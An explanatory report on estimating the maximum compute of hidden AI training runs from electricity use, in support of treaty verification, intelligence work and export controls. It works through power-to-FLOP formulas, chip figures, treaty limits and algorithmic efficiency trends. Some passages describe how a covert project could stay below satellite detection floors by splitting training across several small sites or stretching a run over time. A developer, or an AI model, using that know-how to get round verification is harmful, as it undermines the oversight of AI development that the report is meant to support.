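# Using electricity consumption to bound the scale of hidden AI training

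## What the estimate is for and what it measures

Training a large AI model keeps thousands of specialised computer chips busy for months, and the chips draw electricity the whole time. An outsider who can work out how much electricity a secret project might be drawing can therefore calculate the most computing it could have done, and from that infer something about how capable the resulting model could be. If a state or company is training a model in secret, the estimate puts an upper limit on how large that model could be, but it cannot show whether such a project exists.

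### Who wants to know, and what counts as hidden

Intelligence services have the most direct interest in the estimate. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list national intelligence work among six largely independent ways to check what a state does with its AI chips. They note that a government may be able to do this work without that state's consent.

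Governments negotiating limits on AI would also need this estimate. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty, led by the United States and China, that would cap the size of training runs. Each country would need to be confident that the other had not diverted chips to a secret facility, and Scher and colleagues warn that suspicion alone could cause the treaty to collapse. A credible upper limit on secret training would therefore be useful even if nobody cheated.

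Officials who enforce American export controls on AI chips face a looser version of the problem, since they need to know how much computing power China has despite the controls. The ChinaTalk newsletter article *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a public estimate and expresses hope that the US government keeps a credible one in secret.

The word "hidden" covers several situations. An unknown site is a building full of chips that nobody outside the project has identified. Undeclared use of a known site means that the owner says the data centre is serving customers while some of its chips train a model. Unstated size means that the owner of a openly acknowledged AI data centre doesn't disclose how large it is. This is the ordinary situation with commercial data centres, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* presents a public database built to deal with it. Baker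 and colleagues add a mixed case, an unreported cluster of chips inside a known data centre, and point out that small violations of different kinds could add up to a large one.

The power figure an analyst needs depends on the situation. If the site is unknown, there is no meter to read, so the analyst has to estimate how large a supply could have escaped notice. If a known site is being used for undeclared training, its whole supply caps what the secret run could have consumed, and the hard part is telling secret work from declared work. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looks for the rhythm of training in power meter readings. If the site's size is unstated, the analyst has to estimate its power draw. Because a project may occupy several sites, the calculation uses its power budget, meaning the most electric power it could draw continuously over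 all its sites together.

### Why start from electricity

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* recommends computing hardware as a target for checks, partly because advanced AI cannot do without it and outsiders can detect and measure it. Data and algorithms, by contrast, fit on a disk, and a spy can copy them or a developer can hide them with little trace. The chips need electricity, nearly all of which becomes heat that the operator has to remove. At modern AI sites, the cooling equipment usually spreads over the roof or the ground outside, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. The energy arrives by power line or as fuel for generators on the site. Scher and colleagues observe that even public satellite images show the transmission lines feeding aluminium smelters and desalination plants, whose demand is comparable to that of a large data centre. Burying the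 lines would take a long time, and the digging would show up in satellite images.

Electricity consumption is ambiguous evidence of AI training because many other activities also use electricity. A smelter and a data centre can draw the same amount of power, so Baker and colleagues prefer to keep accounts of chips.

Analysts first reasoned this way about nuclear programmes, as in the American estimates of Soviet enriched uranium. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recounts how an inspection system designed around declared facilities repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, which shows why outside estimates were needed.

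### Training, and the units that measure it

A model of this kind is a list of hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers that determine its output for any input. Training is the search for good values for these numbers. The developers feed in a batch of text or other data, and the chips calculate how each number should change to make the model's answers slightly better. The chips then exchange these corrections so that they all hold the same updated version. Each cycle takes about a second in the simulations of Kimpson and colleagues, and a run repeats it with new batches for weeks or months.

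Because the machines exchange corrections so often, developers like to keep them in one building. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) describes a newer alternative, in which separate "islands" of chips each train their own copy of the model and only occasionally merge their corrections. This takes some extra computing, but developers could in principle spread a large run over hundreds of small sites.

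Work is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) estimate that the most powerful systems of 2024 were trained with roughly 10^25 FLOP, a 1 followed by 25 zeros. The strict limits in proposed treaties range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

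Analysts measure the speed of AI hardware in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the amount of hardware that matches the computing speed of one Nvidia H100 chip, which is about 10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. The H100 runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. Epoch AI compares chips on their 8-bit speed because it believes that most of the largest training runs now use that format, so a chip that is unusually good at 8-bit work gets a higher count than it would under the 16-bit definition. Epoch AI estimates that one Google TPUv7 chip is worth about 2.3 H100s by the 8-bit measure.

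Chips don't run at peak speed for long in real training, because they have to wait for data and for other chips. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a training run achieves, which Parshall assumes is 40%.

A facility draws more electricity than the computers in it, mostly because of cooling. Its overhead factor, called power usage effectiveness (PUE), is the electricity the facility draws divided by what its computers draw. Google's data centres averaged 1.09 in 2025, according to Epoch AI. For its own estimates, Epoch assumes 1.2 at peak load for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else unless it has better evidence. Parshall uses 1.6 for small covert sites. A developer hiding chips behind ordinary air-conditioning will probably have a much higher PUE than Google.

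Power, measured in watts, is the rate at which a site draws electricity, and energy, measured in watt-hours, is the total it draws over a period. A site drawing 10 megawatts (MW) for 100 days uses 24,000 megawatt-hours, as does a site drawing 20 MW for 50 days. With the same kind of chips, equally well used, both finish with the same training compute. Estimating the size of a model from a site's power therefore also requires knowing how long the site drew that power. Sites also usually draw less power than they are built to take. Average consumption is 60–80% of capacity in the data centres that Epoch AI tracks, so an analyst who multiplies capacity by hours will overstate the energy by a quarter to two-thirds.

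### From watts to capability

Every estimate of this kind goes through the same three steps:

1. Find the power that the project draws, or could draw.
2. Convert the power into training compute.
3. Convert the training compute into capability.

An example from Parshall shows how the first two fit together. He started from a training run of 10^27 FLOP and worked out what it would need, but the calculation is easier to follow in reverse. Suppose a hidden project has a power budget of 32 MW. An H100 uses 700 watts by itself, or about 1.6 kilowatts (kW) at the electricity meter once its share of the server and cooling is included, so 32 MW supports 20,000 of them. At 8-bit precision and 40% utilisation, each chip performs about 8 × 10^14 FLOP per second. After 740 days without interruption, the total is 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the 2024 figure. Dividing the total FLOP by the energy used gives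 a conversion factor of roughly 5 × 10^11 FLOP per joule (a joule is one watt for one second). If the developers used 16-bit numbers and everything else stayed the same, the total would be half as large.

Each step has its own error. The power step can be fairly accurate for known sites. Epoch AI finds that its estimate of the power going to a site's computers should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. That figure comes from buildings with satellite images, and often permits or company statements too, so it does not apply to a building that nobody has found.

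Errors in the second step come mostly from not knowing the equipment. Even for the H100, published power figures differ, largely because they count different parts of the server and the building. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, allow 1 kW per chip; Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, allow 1.3; and Parshall allows 1.6. Other chips differ much more. Epoch AI's figures for a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia imply about 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent before any cooling. Newer chips need less power for the same computation. Scher and Thiergart put the improvement in performance per watt at about 1.6-fold a year, so misjudging the hardware's age by two years changes the estimate by a factor of about 2.5. Wasil and colleagues think energy readings can give a reasonable approximation of the FLOP a facility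 has performed, but warn that coarse readings may expose only large violations.

The third step, from training compute to capability, is the least secure because the same compute buys more capability as methods improve. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute a given level of capability requires. Scher and colleagues cite two models that were near the frontier in 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which used about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP respectively, less than the largest runs of the year before. An outsider who knew a secret project's training compute exactly would still have to guess how efficient its methods were. Errors in the earlier steps also multiply. If the power figure is 1.4 times too high and the conversion 1.6 times too high, the training compute estimate is more than double the true value, even before any error in estimating capability.

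### Upper bounds, best guesses and detection floors

Three quite different numbers can come out of this work, and a reader needs to know which one is on offer.

An upper bound is a figure that the true value cannot exceed if the stated assumptions hold. Koopmanschap and Barten give a rough one based on chips. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips in the world, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further investigation would account for most of the rest and leave something like a million, so the largest hidden cluster can hold about a million chips at most, though the real number might be zero. This bound assumes that hidden training uses chips with no known owner, so it does not cover a known owner using traced chips for an undeclared run.

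A best guess is an analyst's estimate of the actual value, which may be higher or lower. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of power for its computers and about 81,000 H100-equivalents of computing capacity, based on satellite images, the cooling equipment, company statements and what is known about Huawei's chips.

A best guess uses typical values, but an upper bound must give every unknown the value that most favours the hidden developer. The analyst therefore assumes the most efficient chips the project could have obtained, high utilisation, an overhead factor near Google's and no downtime, even while doubting that a covert site would achieve any of these.

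A detection floor is the facility size, in megawatts, below which a given search method tends to miss facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten put it at about 10 MW for satellite images, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, assuming the operator doesn't try to conceal the site. A thorough satellite search that finds nothing therefore limits each site to about 10 MW, but a secret project could have many sites. Ten sites of 9 MW each could all escape the same search while drawing 90 MW in total.

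## From megawatts to training compute

### The formula and a worked case

The conversion from a power budget to training compute fits on one line:

*training compute = (power ÷ overhead factor ÷ watts per chip) × peak speed × utilisation × time*

The part in brackets is the number of chips the supply can run. "Watts per chip" includes each chip's share of the ordinary processors, memory and network switches that support it. Time is in seconds.

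Suppose a project draws 10 MW for 100 days and uses H100s. Epoch AI's *Estimation* multiplies the chip's 700 watts by 1.82 to cover the rest of the computer hardware, which gives about 1.27 kW. With an overhead factor of 1.1, about as low as Google's, each H100 needs 1.4 kW at the meter. Koopmanschap and Barten allow only 1.0 kW per chip. The supply can therefore run between 7,100 and 10,000 chips.

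At 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. Over 100 days (8.64 million seconds), each chip performs about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP. The whole project performs 2.5 to 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a few times the figure Wasil and colleagues give for the most powerful systems of 2024. This works out to 2.9 to 4.0 × 10^11 FLOP per joule, so one megawatt of H100s performs roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days.

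These figures are generous to the hidden developer. With Epoch AI's usual overhead factor of 1.4 for smaller operators, an H100 takes 1.8 kW and the total falls to 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Newer systems also draw much more power than their chips alone. For Nvidia's GB200 computers, Epoch AI calculates that a server draws 1.53 times as much as its AI chips, that switches and other equipment add 14%, and that cooling and electrical losses multiply the result by 1.4. In total, the site draws 2.44 watts for every watt the AI chips use.

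A SpaceX stock-market filing provides a check on the first of those numbers. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the filing describes about 110,000 GB200 chips in Memphis running on about 210 MW of "compute power", which Epoch AI takes to mean server power. That comes to 1.9 kW per chip. The chip is rated at 1.2 kW, so a factor of 1.53 predicts 1.84 kW, within 4% of the figure from the filing.

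### Newer chips and less precise numbers

Nvidia's newest AI chip in late 2026 is Rubin. Nvidia states that a 100 MW facility can hold 40,000 of them, or 2.5 kW per chip with everything included, so 10 MW can run 4,000. Each chip's peak speed is 4 × 10^15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, 17.5 × 10^15 at 8-bit and 35 × 10^15 at 4-bit. With the same 40% utilisation and 100 days, the project would reach 5.5 × 10^25, 2.4 × 10^26 or 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP respectively.

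The 2.5 kW is the manufacturer's figure for a facility that follows its own design, and ordinary sites may need more. CUDO Compute's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*, a vendor's product page, lists a rack of 72 Rubin chips at 190 to 230 kW, or 2.6 to 3.2 kW per chip before cooling. Adding Epoch AI's 14% for other equipment and applying an overhead factor of 1.2 raises this to 3.6–4.4 kW, which lowers the 8-bit total to 1.4–1.7 × 10^26 FLOP. An upper bound should use Nvidia's figure, while a best guess should probably use the one based on rack power.

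The same calculation works for other chips. The totals below are for 10 MW over 100 days, at 40% utilisation and an overhead factor of 1.2. The last row omits that factor because Nvidia's figure already includes the overhead. The 16-bit totals for the first three rows assume that those chips run half as fast at 16 bits as at 8, as the H100 does.

| Chips | 16-bit total (FLOP) | 8-bit total (FLOP) |
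|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 1.4 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2.3 × 10^25 | 4.5 × 10^25 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 6.6 × 10^25 |
| Nvidia Rubin, from rack ratings | 3.2–3.8 × 10^25 | 1.4–1.7 × 10^26 |
| Nvidia Rubin, from Nvidia's 100 MW figure | 5.5 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^26 |

Moving from the GB200 to Rubin adds little compute at 16 bits if the rack ratings are right, but more than doubles the total at 8 bits. An analyst who assumes 16-bit training will therefore underestimate a project with new chips by much more than one with old chips. The real gain from 8-bit arithmetic is somewhat smaller than the difference in peak speeds, because developers usually keep some steps at higher precision. A treaty limit in FLOP counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one unless the treaty specifies otherwise.

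The Huawei row comes from the site in Inner Mongolia and approximates what a developer under export controls could do with domestic chips. With the same electricity, these chips produce between a fifth and a ninth of the compute that Rubin would at 8 bits. Huawei's next generation may not close the gap. Epoch AI projects that the site's last planned building will add 37,000 H100-equivalents and 135 MW, or about 3.6 kW per H100-equivalent, compared with 2.1 kW today.

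Even among Nvidia's customers, those with older chips need more power for the same compute. The older of SpaceXAI's two large data centres in Memphis mixes H100s, H200s and B200s, and the figures in Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* imply that its computers need 1.23 kW per H100-equivalent. Colossus 2, which has only the later B200 and B300 chips, needs about 0.85 kW. However, a sanctioned developer might have smuggled in newer chips, so an upper bound can assume old hardware only if independent evidence shows what the developer could buy.

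### How fast the hardware improves

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports that the FLOP per joule of leading chips has doubled about every two years. The H100 reaches 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule at 16 bits, and Meta's MTIA reaches up to 2.1 × 10^12. These are peak figures for the chip alone. Overheads and 40% utilisation reduce the figure for a whole facility to about a fifth to a quarter of the peak.

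At 40% growth a year, the training compute that 10 MW can support nearly quadruples in four years. Between the H100 in 2022 and Rubin four years later, peak FLOP per joule rose by roughly 1.6 to 2.3 times at 16 bits, but 3.5 to 5 times at 8 bits, assuming that the H100 takes 1.0 to 1.4 kW and Rubin takes 2.5 kW, Nvidia's figure. Much of the recent improvement has come from making chips better at less precise arithmetic, so a trend measured at 16 bits understates the gain for developers who train at 8 bits.

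Better chips explain only part of the growth in training compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that frontier training compute has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the power needed for training was doubling annually as of 2025. Doubling power and improving efficiency 1.4-fold together give 2.8-fold growth. The remaining factor of about 1.8 a year must come from other sources, such as longer runs and lower precision. A hidden project with a fixed power supply gets none of the growth from added power, but it can still benefit from the other sources of growth, including better chips.

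### The limits in proposed agreements, in megawatts

The formula can also be used in reverse to calculate the power that a violation would need. Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits in four proposals. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) sets the training limit at 10^25 FLOP. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) both set it at 10^27 FLOP.

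The limits below are for a 100-day run at 40% utilisation. The H100 column is for 16-bit numbers and 1.0 to 1.4 kW per chip, and the Rubin column is for 8-bit numbers and 2.5 kW per chip.

| Limit | Proposal | H100s | Power on H100s | Power on Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Scher and colleagues | 290 | 0.3–0.4 MW | 0.04 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 2,900 | 3–4 MW | 0.4 MW |
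| 10^27 FLOP | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 290,000 | 300–400 MW | 40 MW |
| 16 H100s (monitoring only) | Scher and colleagues | 16 | about 20 kW | about 5 kW |

Only training at the 10^27 limit requires well over the roughly 10 MW at which satellite searches begin to miss data centres. A violator would need a third of a gigawatt using H100s. Using Rubin chips, it would need 40 MW, which is still a substantial industrial load but could be split among five buildings of 8 MW each. No method that looks for large buildings could detect training at the 10^25 limit, and training at the 10^24 limit takes 17 Rubin chips, less than a quarter of one rack.

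The 16-chip monitoring limit is about 20 kW, roughly what 17 average American homes use. It is set so far below the others because it keeps any single unmonitored cluster from breaking the training limit in a reasonable time. Sixteen H100s at 40% utilisation would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, though eighteen such clusters working together could do it in 100 days.

Miotti and colleagues would also cap a cluster's speed at 10^19 FLOP per second, and Aguirre would cap it at 10^20. If these caps refer to peak speed, they can be converted into power without assuming a utilisation or training time. A cluster of H100s would reach the first cap at 10 to 14 MW and the second at 100 to 140 MW. Miotti and colleagues' speed cap is much stricter than their other limit, because a cluster running at the cap would take almost eight years to perform 10^27 FLOP.

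*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes "compute accounting" for declared data centres. The operator shows what its chips were doing, and inspectors check that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours. A site with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours in a year, so its operator would have to account for more than 99% of them to rule out such a run.

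### The largest known runs and sites

Openly acknowledged projects already far exceed most of these limits. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky) puts recent frontier training runs at around 10^26 FLOP. *Frontier training power draw* (Poleg) uses Epoch AI's database of models to track the power of the largest run to date, which was over 100 MW in August 2026. The two figures are consistent, because 100 MW of H100s would perform 10^26 FLOP in 30 to 40 days at 16-bit precision, and newer chips would need less time.

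The largest sites could do far more. In late November 2026 Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW of computer power and 1.475 million H100-equivalents. Using 8-bit numbers at 40% utilisation, it could perform 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, or 10^26 FLOP in about a day. The next four sites have between 636 and 1,037 MW and could each perform 5 to 7 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. Amazon's site at New Carlisle in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, is second in power but third in computing capacity, because it needs about 1.27 kW per H100-equivalent.

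Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* cautions that a data centre may run many jobs at once or divide its chips between users. The biggest site could supply a hundred times the compute that recent training runs have used, so a bound based on site power can be very loose. The gap might well be smaller for a secret site, since its owner would have fewer other uses for the chips.

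### The error budget

The ranges below give plausible values for each factor in the formula at a site that an analyst has found but knows little about. They assume the site's chips fall somewhere between Huawei's and those in Colossus 2. The power row uses Epoch AI's margin of error for the computer power of known sites.

| Factor | Range | High ÷ low | What could narrow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 1.4 times too low to 1.4 times too high | 2.0 | Permits, cooling units, grid connection |
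| Overhead factor | 1.1 to 1.6 | 1.5 | Type of cooling, climate |
| Computer power per H100-equivalent | 0.85 to 2.1 kW | 2.5 | Evidence of which chips the owner could buy |
| Precision | 16-bit or 8-bit | 2.0 | Knowledge of the chip, in part |
| Utilisation | 15% to 50% | 3.3 | Very little from outside |
| Time | 100 days to a year | 3.7 | Repeated images, meter readings |

Setting every factor to its lowest value and setting every factor to its highest give answers that differ about 170-fold, but errors rarely all point the same way. If they are independent, the usual rule for combining them gives a range of about ninefold, or a factor of three on either side of the middle. Independence is a generous assumption, because a developer with restricted hardware may do badly on several factors at once, which would widen the range. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*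 (Denain and Wu, 2026), for example, assumes only 15 to 35% utilisation for Chinese developers using the H800, a chip with the H100's peak speed but slower memory and connections.

Power is one of the easier factors to estimate at a site that outsiders can photograph. Epoch AI's six estimates for each building of OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, based on evidence such as cooling equipment, chips and company reports, ranged from 139 to 190 MW. Cooling equipment also indicates the power of the computers fairly directly, so an analyst who uses it can leave out the overhead factor. If the analyst also knows the chips and the dates of the run, the combined range narrows from ninefold to about fivefold. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from utilisation, which depends on software and networking that outsiders cannot see.

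Because errors may not cancel, an upper bound for 10 MW over 100 days in late 2026 has to assume Rubin chips at 2.5 kW each, 4-bit arithmetic and perhaps 50% utilisation. This gives 6 × 10^26 FLOP, about 20 times the H100 result.

A developer can also reduce the power it needs by training for longer. Stretching a 10^25 FLOP run over a year cuts it from 3–4 MW to about 1 MW. A 10 MW site full of H100s would perform 0.9 to 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year at 16-bit precision, about the size of a recent frontier run. But the model would come out late. The largest open runs grow fivefold in a year at the present rate, and the developer would be stuck with many of the design choices it made at the start. A state might accept that if it only wanted to break a treaty limit, but probably not if it were racing a competitor.

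Developers can also split a training run across several sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that data centres with as few as 5,000 chips each might jointly carry out a large run. With H100s, each data centre would draw 5 to 7 MW, and six together could perform 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, minus the compute lost to long-distance communication.

### One run is not the whole effort

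Developers use much of their computing for work other than the final training run. They test ideas in smaller runs, generate synthetic training data with existing models, and train models that they never release. A project that has to work out for itself how to build a strong model will need to do the same, and all of this work will draw on the same power budget as the final run.

Denain and Wu estimated how much of three companies' spending on research and development compute went to the final training runs of released models. For OpenAI, which spent about $5 billion in 2024, the share was 9.6%. Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. MiniMax had spent $141 million in a year and Z.ai $216 million. To find the cost of the final runs, Denain and Wu took the training compute of each released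 model, divided it by the chip's peak speed and utilisation to get chip-hours, and multiplied by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Final runs made up 22.6% of the total for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai.

The MiniMax figure is uncertain because about 40% of the company's estimated final-run spending is for one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers the final runs' share to 12.2%, but that is too low because the total still includes research on those models. All three shares are also of spending, whereas the power calculation requires shares of FLOP. Experiments tend to use chips less fully than final runs do, so the final runs' share of FLOP may be higher than their share of spending.

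Applying these shares to a secret project considerably lowers the best estimate of the compute used in its final training run. The 10 MW site with H100s performs 0.9 to 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. If between 9.6% and 22.6% of that goes into the final run, the run gets about 0.9 to 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP. A power budget that looked sufficient for a recent frontier model would then support only the training compute of a frontier model from about 2024.

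The upper bound does not change, because a developer that already knows what works can skip most of the experiments. It might have stolen the methods, read about them or copied them from a competitor's model. Denain and Wu looked for this effect in their data and found mixed evidence. MiniMax, which Anthropic accused of extracting over 13 million exchanges from its Claude model for training, puts a larger share into final runs than OpenAI does. Z.ai also trails the frontier, but its share is close to OpenAI's. A secret project inside a company or state that also trains models openly would have the same advantage, because it could run its experiments openly and hide only the final run.

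Reinforcement learning also complicates the conversion. In this stage the model attempts tasks, such as programming problems, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Denain and Wu count it as part of the final run. The chips spend much of their time generating the attempts, which uses them less efficiently than ordinary training does. Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20% utilisation in the body of their article and 1 to 10% in its appendix. A megawatt used for reinforcement learning therefore yields perhaps a quarter as many FLOP as one used for ordinary training, or less. Scher and colleagues have a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for training applied to a finished model. Reaching it in 100 days takes about 30 H100s at 40% utilisation or about 115 at 10%, so training at 10% would need up to 0.16 MW.

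Commercial developers use much of their computing to serve customers as well as for research, but a hidden project would not need to serve customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents and 1.9 GW in 2025, divided roughly evenly between research and serving users. A secret project would need a little under 1 GW of similar equipment to match OpenAI's research effort that year, and considerably less if it could copy the results.

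## How fast the power needed for a given capability falls

The conversions above hold for one date. Training a model of today's capability will take less electricity next year, because new chips do more work per joule and developers find ways to reach the same capability with less training compute. Epoch AI estimates that chips' energy efficiency improves about 1.4-fold a year. The gain from better methods is probably larger, but researchers' estimates of it range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year. A bound based on power might stay useful for three years at the low end of that range and about six months at the high end.

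### What algorithmic efficiency means

Suppose a developer needs 10^25 FLOP to reach a certain test score with last year's methods and 5 × 10^24 FLOP with this year's. Algorithmic efficiency has doubled, which researchers express as a compute-equivalent gain of 2. The gain is the factor by which someone using the old methods would have to increase training compute to match the new ones.

The word "algorithmic" is too narrow, because the measure includes everything other than compute, such as better training data. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge argues that most of what is called algorithmic progress comes from better data. Developers used to train on fairly raw web pages, but now they filter the pages heavily and add text written by other models. The distinction doesn't matter for a power estimate, because better algorithms and better data both let the same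 megawatts produce a more capable model.

### Estimates from published models

One way to measure algorithmic efficiency is to collect the results of many published models and fit an equation to them. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did this for models from 2012 to 2023. They gathered results for over 400 models on three standard collections of text, and 231 of the models came with enough information to use. The results measure loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next word. The equation, slightly simplified, is:

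*loss = A ÷ (effective parameters)^α + B ÷ (effective data)^β*

Parameters are the numbers that make up the model. The effective parameter count and the effective amount of training data are the real figures, each multiplied by a factor that grows at a constant yearly rate. The fitting procedure finds the two rates that best match the results. A 2020 model therefore performs like a larger 2015 model trained on more data. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the amount of data, so the two rates together give the growth in compute efficiency.

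Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the equation and judged each by how well it predicted models they had left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold fall each year. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or from a 6.3-fold to a 1.8-fold fall each year.

Extending the trend back to 2014 implies a 22,000-fold gain by 2023, while the compute used in the largest runs grew about a million-fold. Ho and colleagues were wary of the 22,000-fold figure because they never observed a gain of even 10,000-fold in their data, and because better methods tended to arrive together with bigger runs, which makes their effects hard to separate. Their equation also assumes, falsely, that all developers at a given date are equally skilled. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February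 2026), Anson Ho describes Parker Whitfill's objection that unequal skill could bias the result in either direction and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. Ho calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". With newer data, the 2024 method still gives about 3-fold a year, but the confidence interval has widened to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold.

A simpler approach is to choose a capability level, find each model that reached it with less training compute than any model before, and draw a line through them. Aaron Scher did this in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI risk. He combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on an index of many benchmarks. Using a weighted average over capability levels, he found that the required compute fell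 about 60-fold a year, halving every two months. The median was 16-fold a year.

Each line like these is based on only a handful of models, and an unusual pair can produce an absurd slope. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. Ho points out that this pair alone would imply a gain of more than 200 million-fold (5^12) a year. Scher prefers the median for this reason. In the online discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, he concedes that many proprietary models are missing because nobody outside the companies knows their training compute, but he expects their absence to make his estimate too low.

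*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many benchmarks on one scale and applies both approaches. According to Ho, the equation gives about 6-fold a year and the direct comparison of models gives about 10-fold, though individual comparisons range from 2-fold to 400-fold.

Ho's best guess is that efficiency improves 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold. His estimate includes post-training, in which developers refine a model that has already learned from general text, for example by reinforcement learning. He is uneasy about the number because GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a 10-fold annual gain would make the later model's methods about a million times more efficient, although the two designs are not very different. Comparing GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, which used about the same training compute but does much better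 on a broad multiple-choice exam, gives a lower estimate of between 2-fold and 5-fold a year.

### Experiments that retrain models

Researchers can instead train models themselves, with and without particular improvements, and measure the difference. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) replaced one component at a time in a small modern language model with its older equivalent, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most replacements increased the compute needed by less than a factor of 2.

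The improvements also overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues compared the modern model with an LSTM, the kind of network language researchers favoured before the Transformer appeared in 2017. Multiplying the individual gains predicted that the modern model would be 21.7 times as efficient, but it measured only 7.9 times as efficient. Including other researchers' estimates for improvements that Gundlach and colleagues could not test, such as better data, brought the total to 76 times, still far below 22,000.

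Most of the missing gain seems to come from improvements that are worth more in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. At an easy loss target the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute, and at a harder one 29 times less. They extrapolated the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023, and obtained these gains:

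| Improvement | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold |
| All together | about 3,360-fold |

The total is equivalent to a 2.1-fold gain each year from 2012 to 2023. For a run of 10^16 FLOP, the whole decade of progress might amount to a factor of 20, less than the gain from hardware in the same period. However, the headline result is extrapolated five orders of magnitude beyond the data, since the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, according to Ho.

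Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested data and training recipes separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one openly published recipe and one public collection of text, starting with GPT-2's recipe and a collection of web pages linked from Reddit, which contained 9 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained models on the combinations using up to 10^19 FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data were worth a factor of 12.0 and better recipes a factor of 3.7.

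The gains overlapped here too. The newest recipe and data together improved on the 2019 recipe and data by 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in total, less than the 44-fold product of the separate gains (12.0 and 3.7). In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach finds a similar rate of about 1.6-fold a year with data and model size held fixed.

### Why the estimates disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. The retraining experiments leave out post-training, where developers have recently made much of their progress. Early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, gained roughly as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from a tenfold increase in training compute. Observational studies include some of that gain, but they also include any gain from tuning models to the benchmarks, which raises scores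 more than it improves performance on other work.

If new methods help mainly in large training runs, a small project benefits less from them, as Gundlach and colleagues conclude. But a 10 MW site full of H100s performs 2.5 to 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, about two thousand times the level to which they extrapolated. A hidden project that size already gets nearly all the benefit of the Transformer. It could miss out only on future methods that need runs of perhaps 10^27 FLOP to be worth using.

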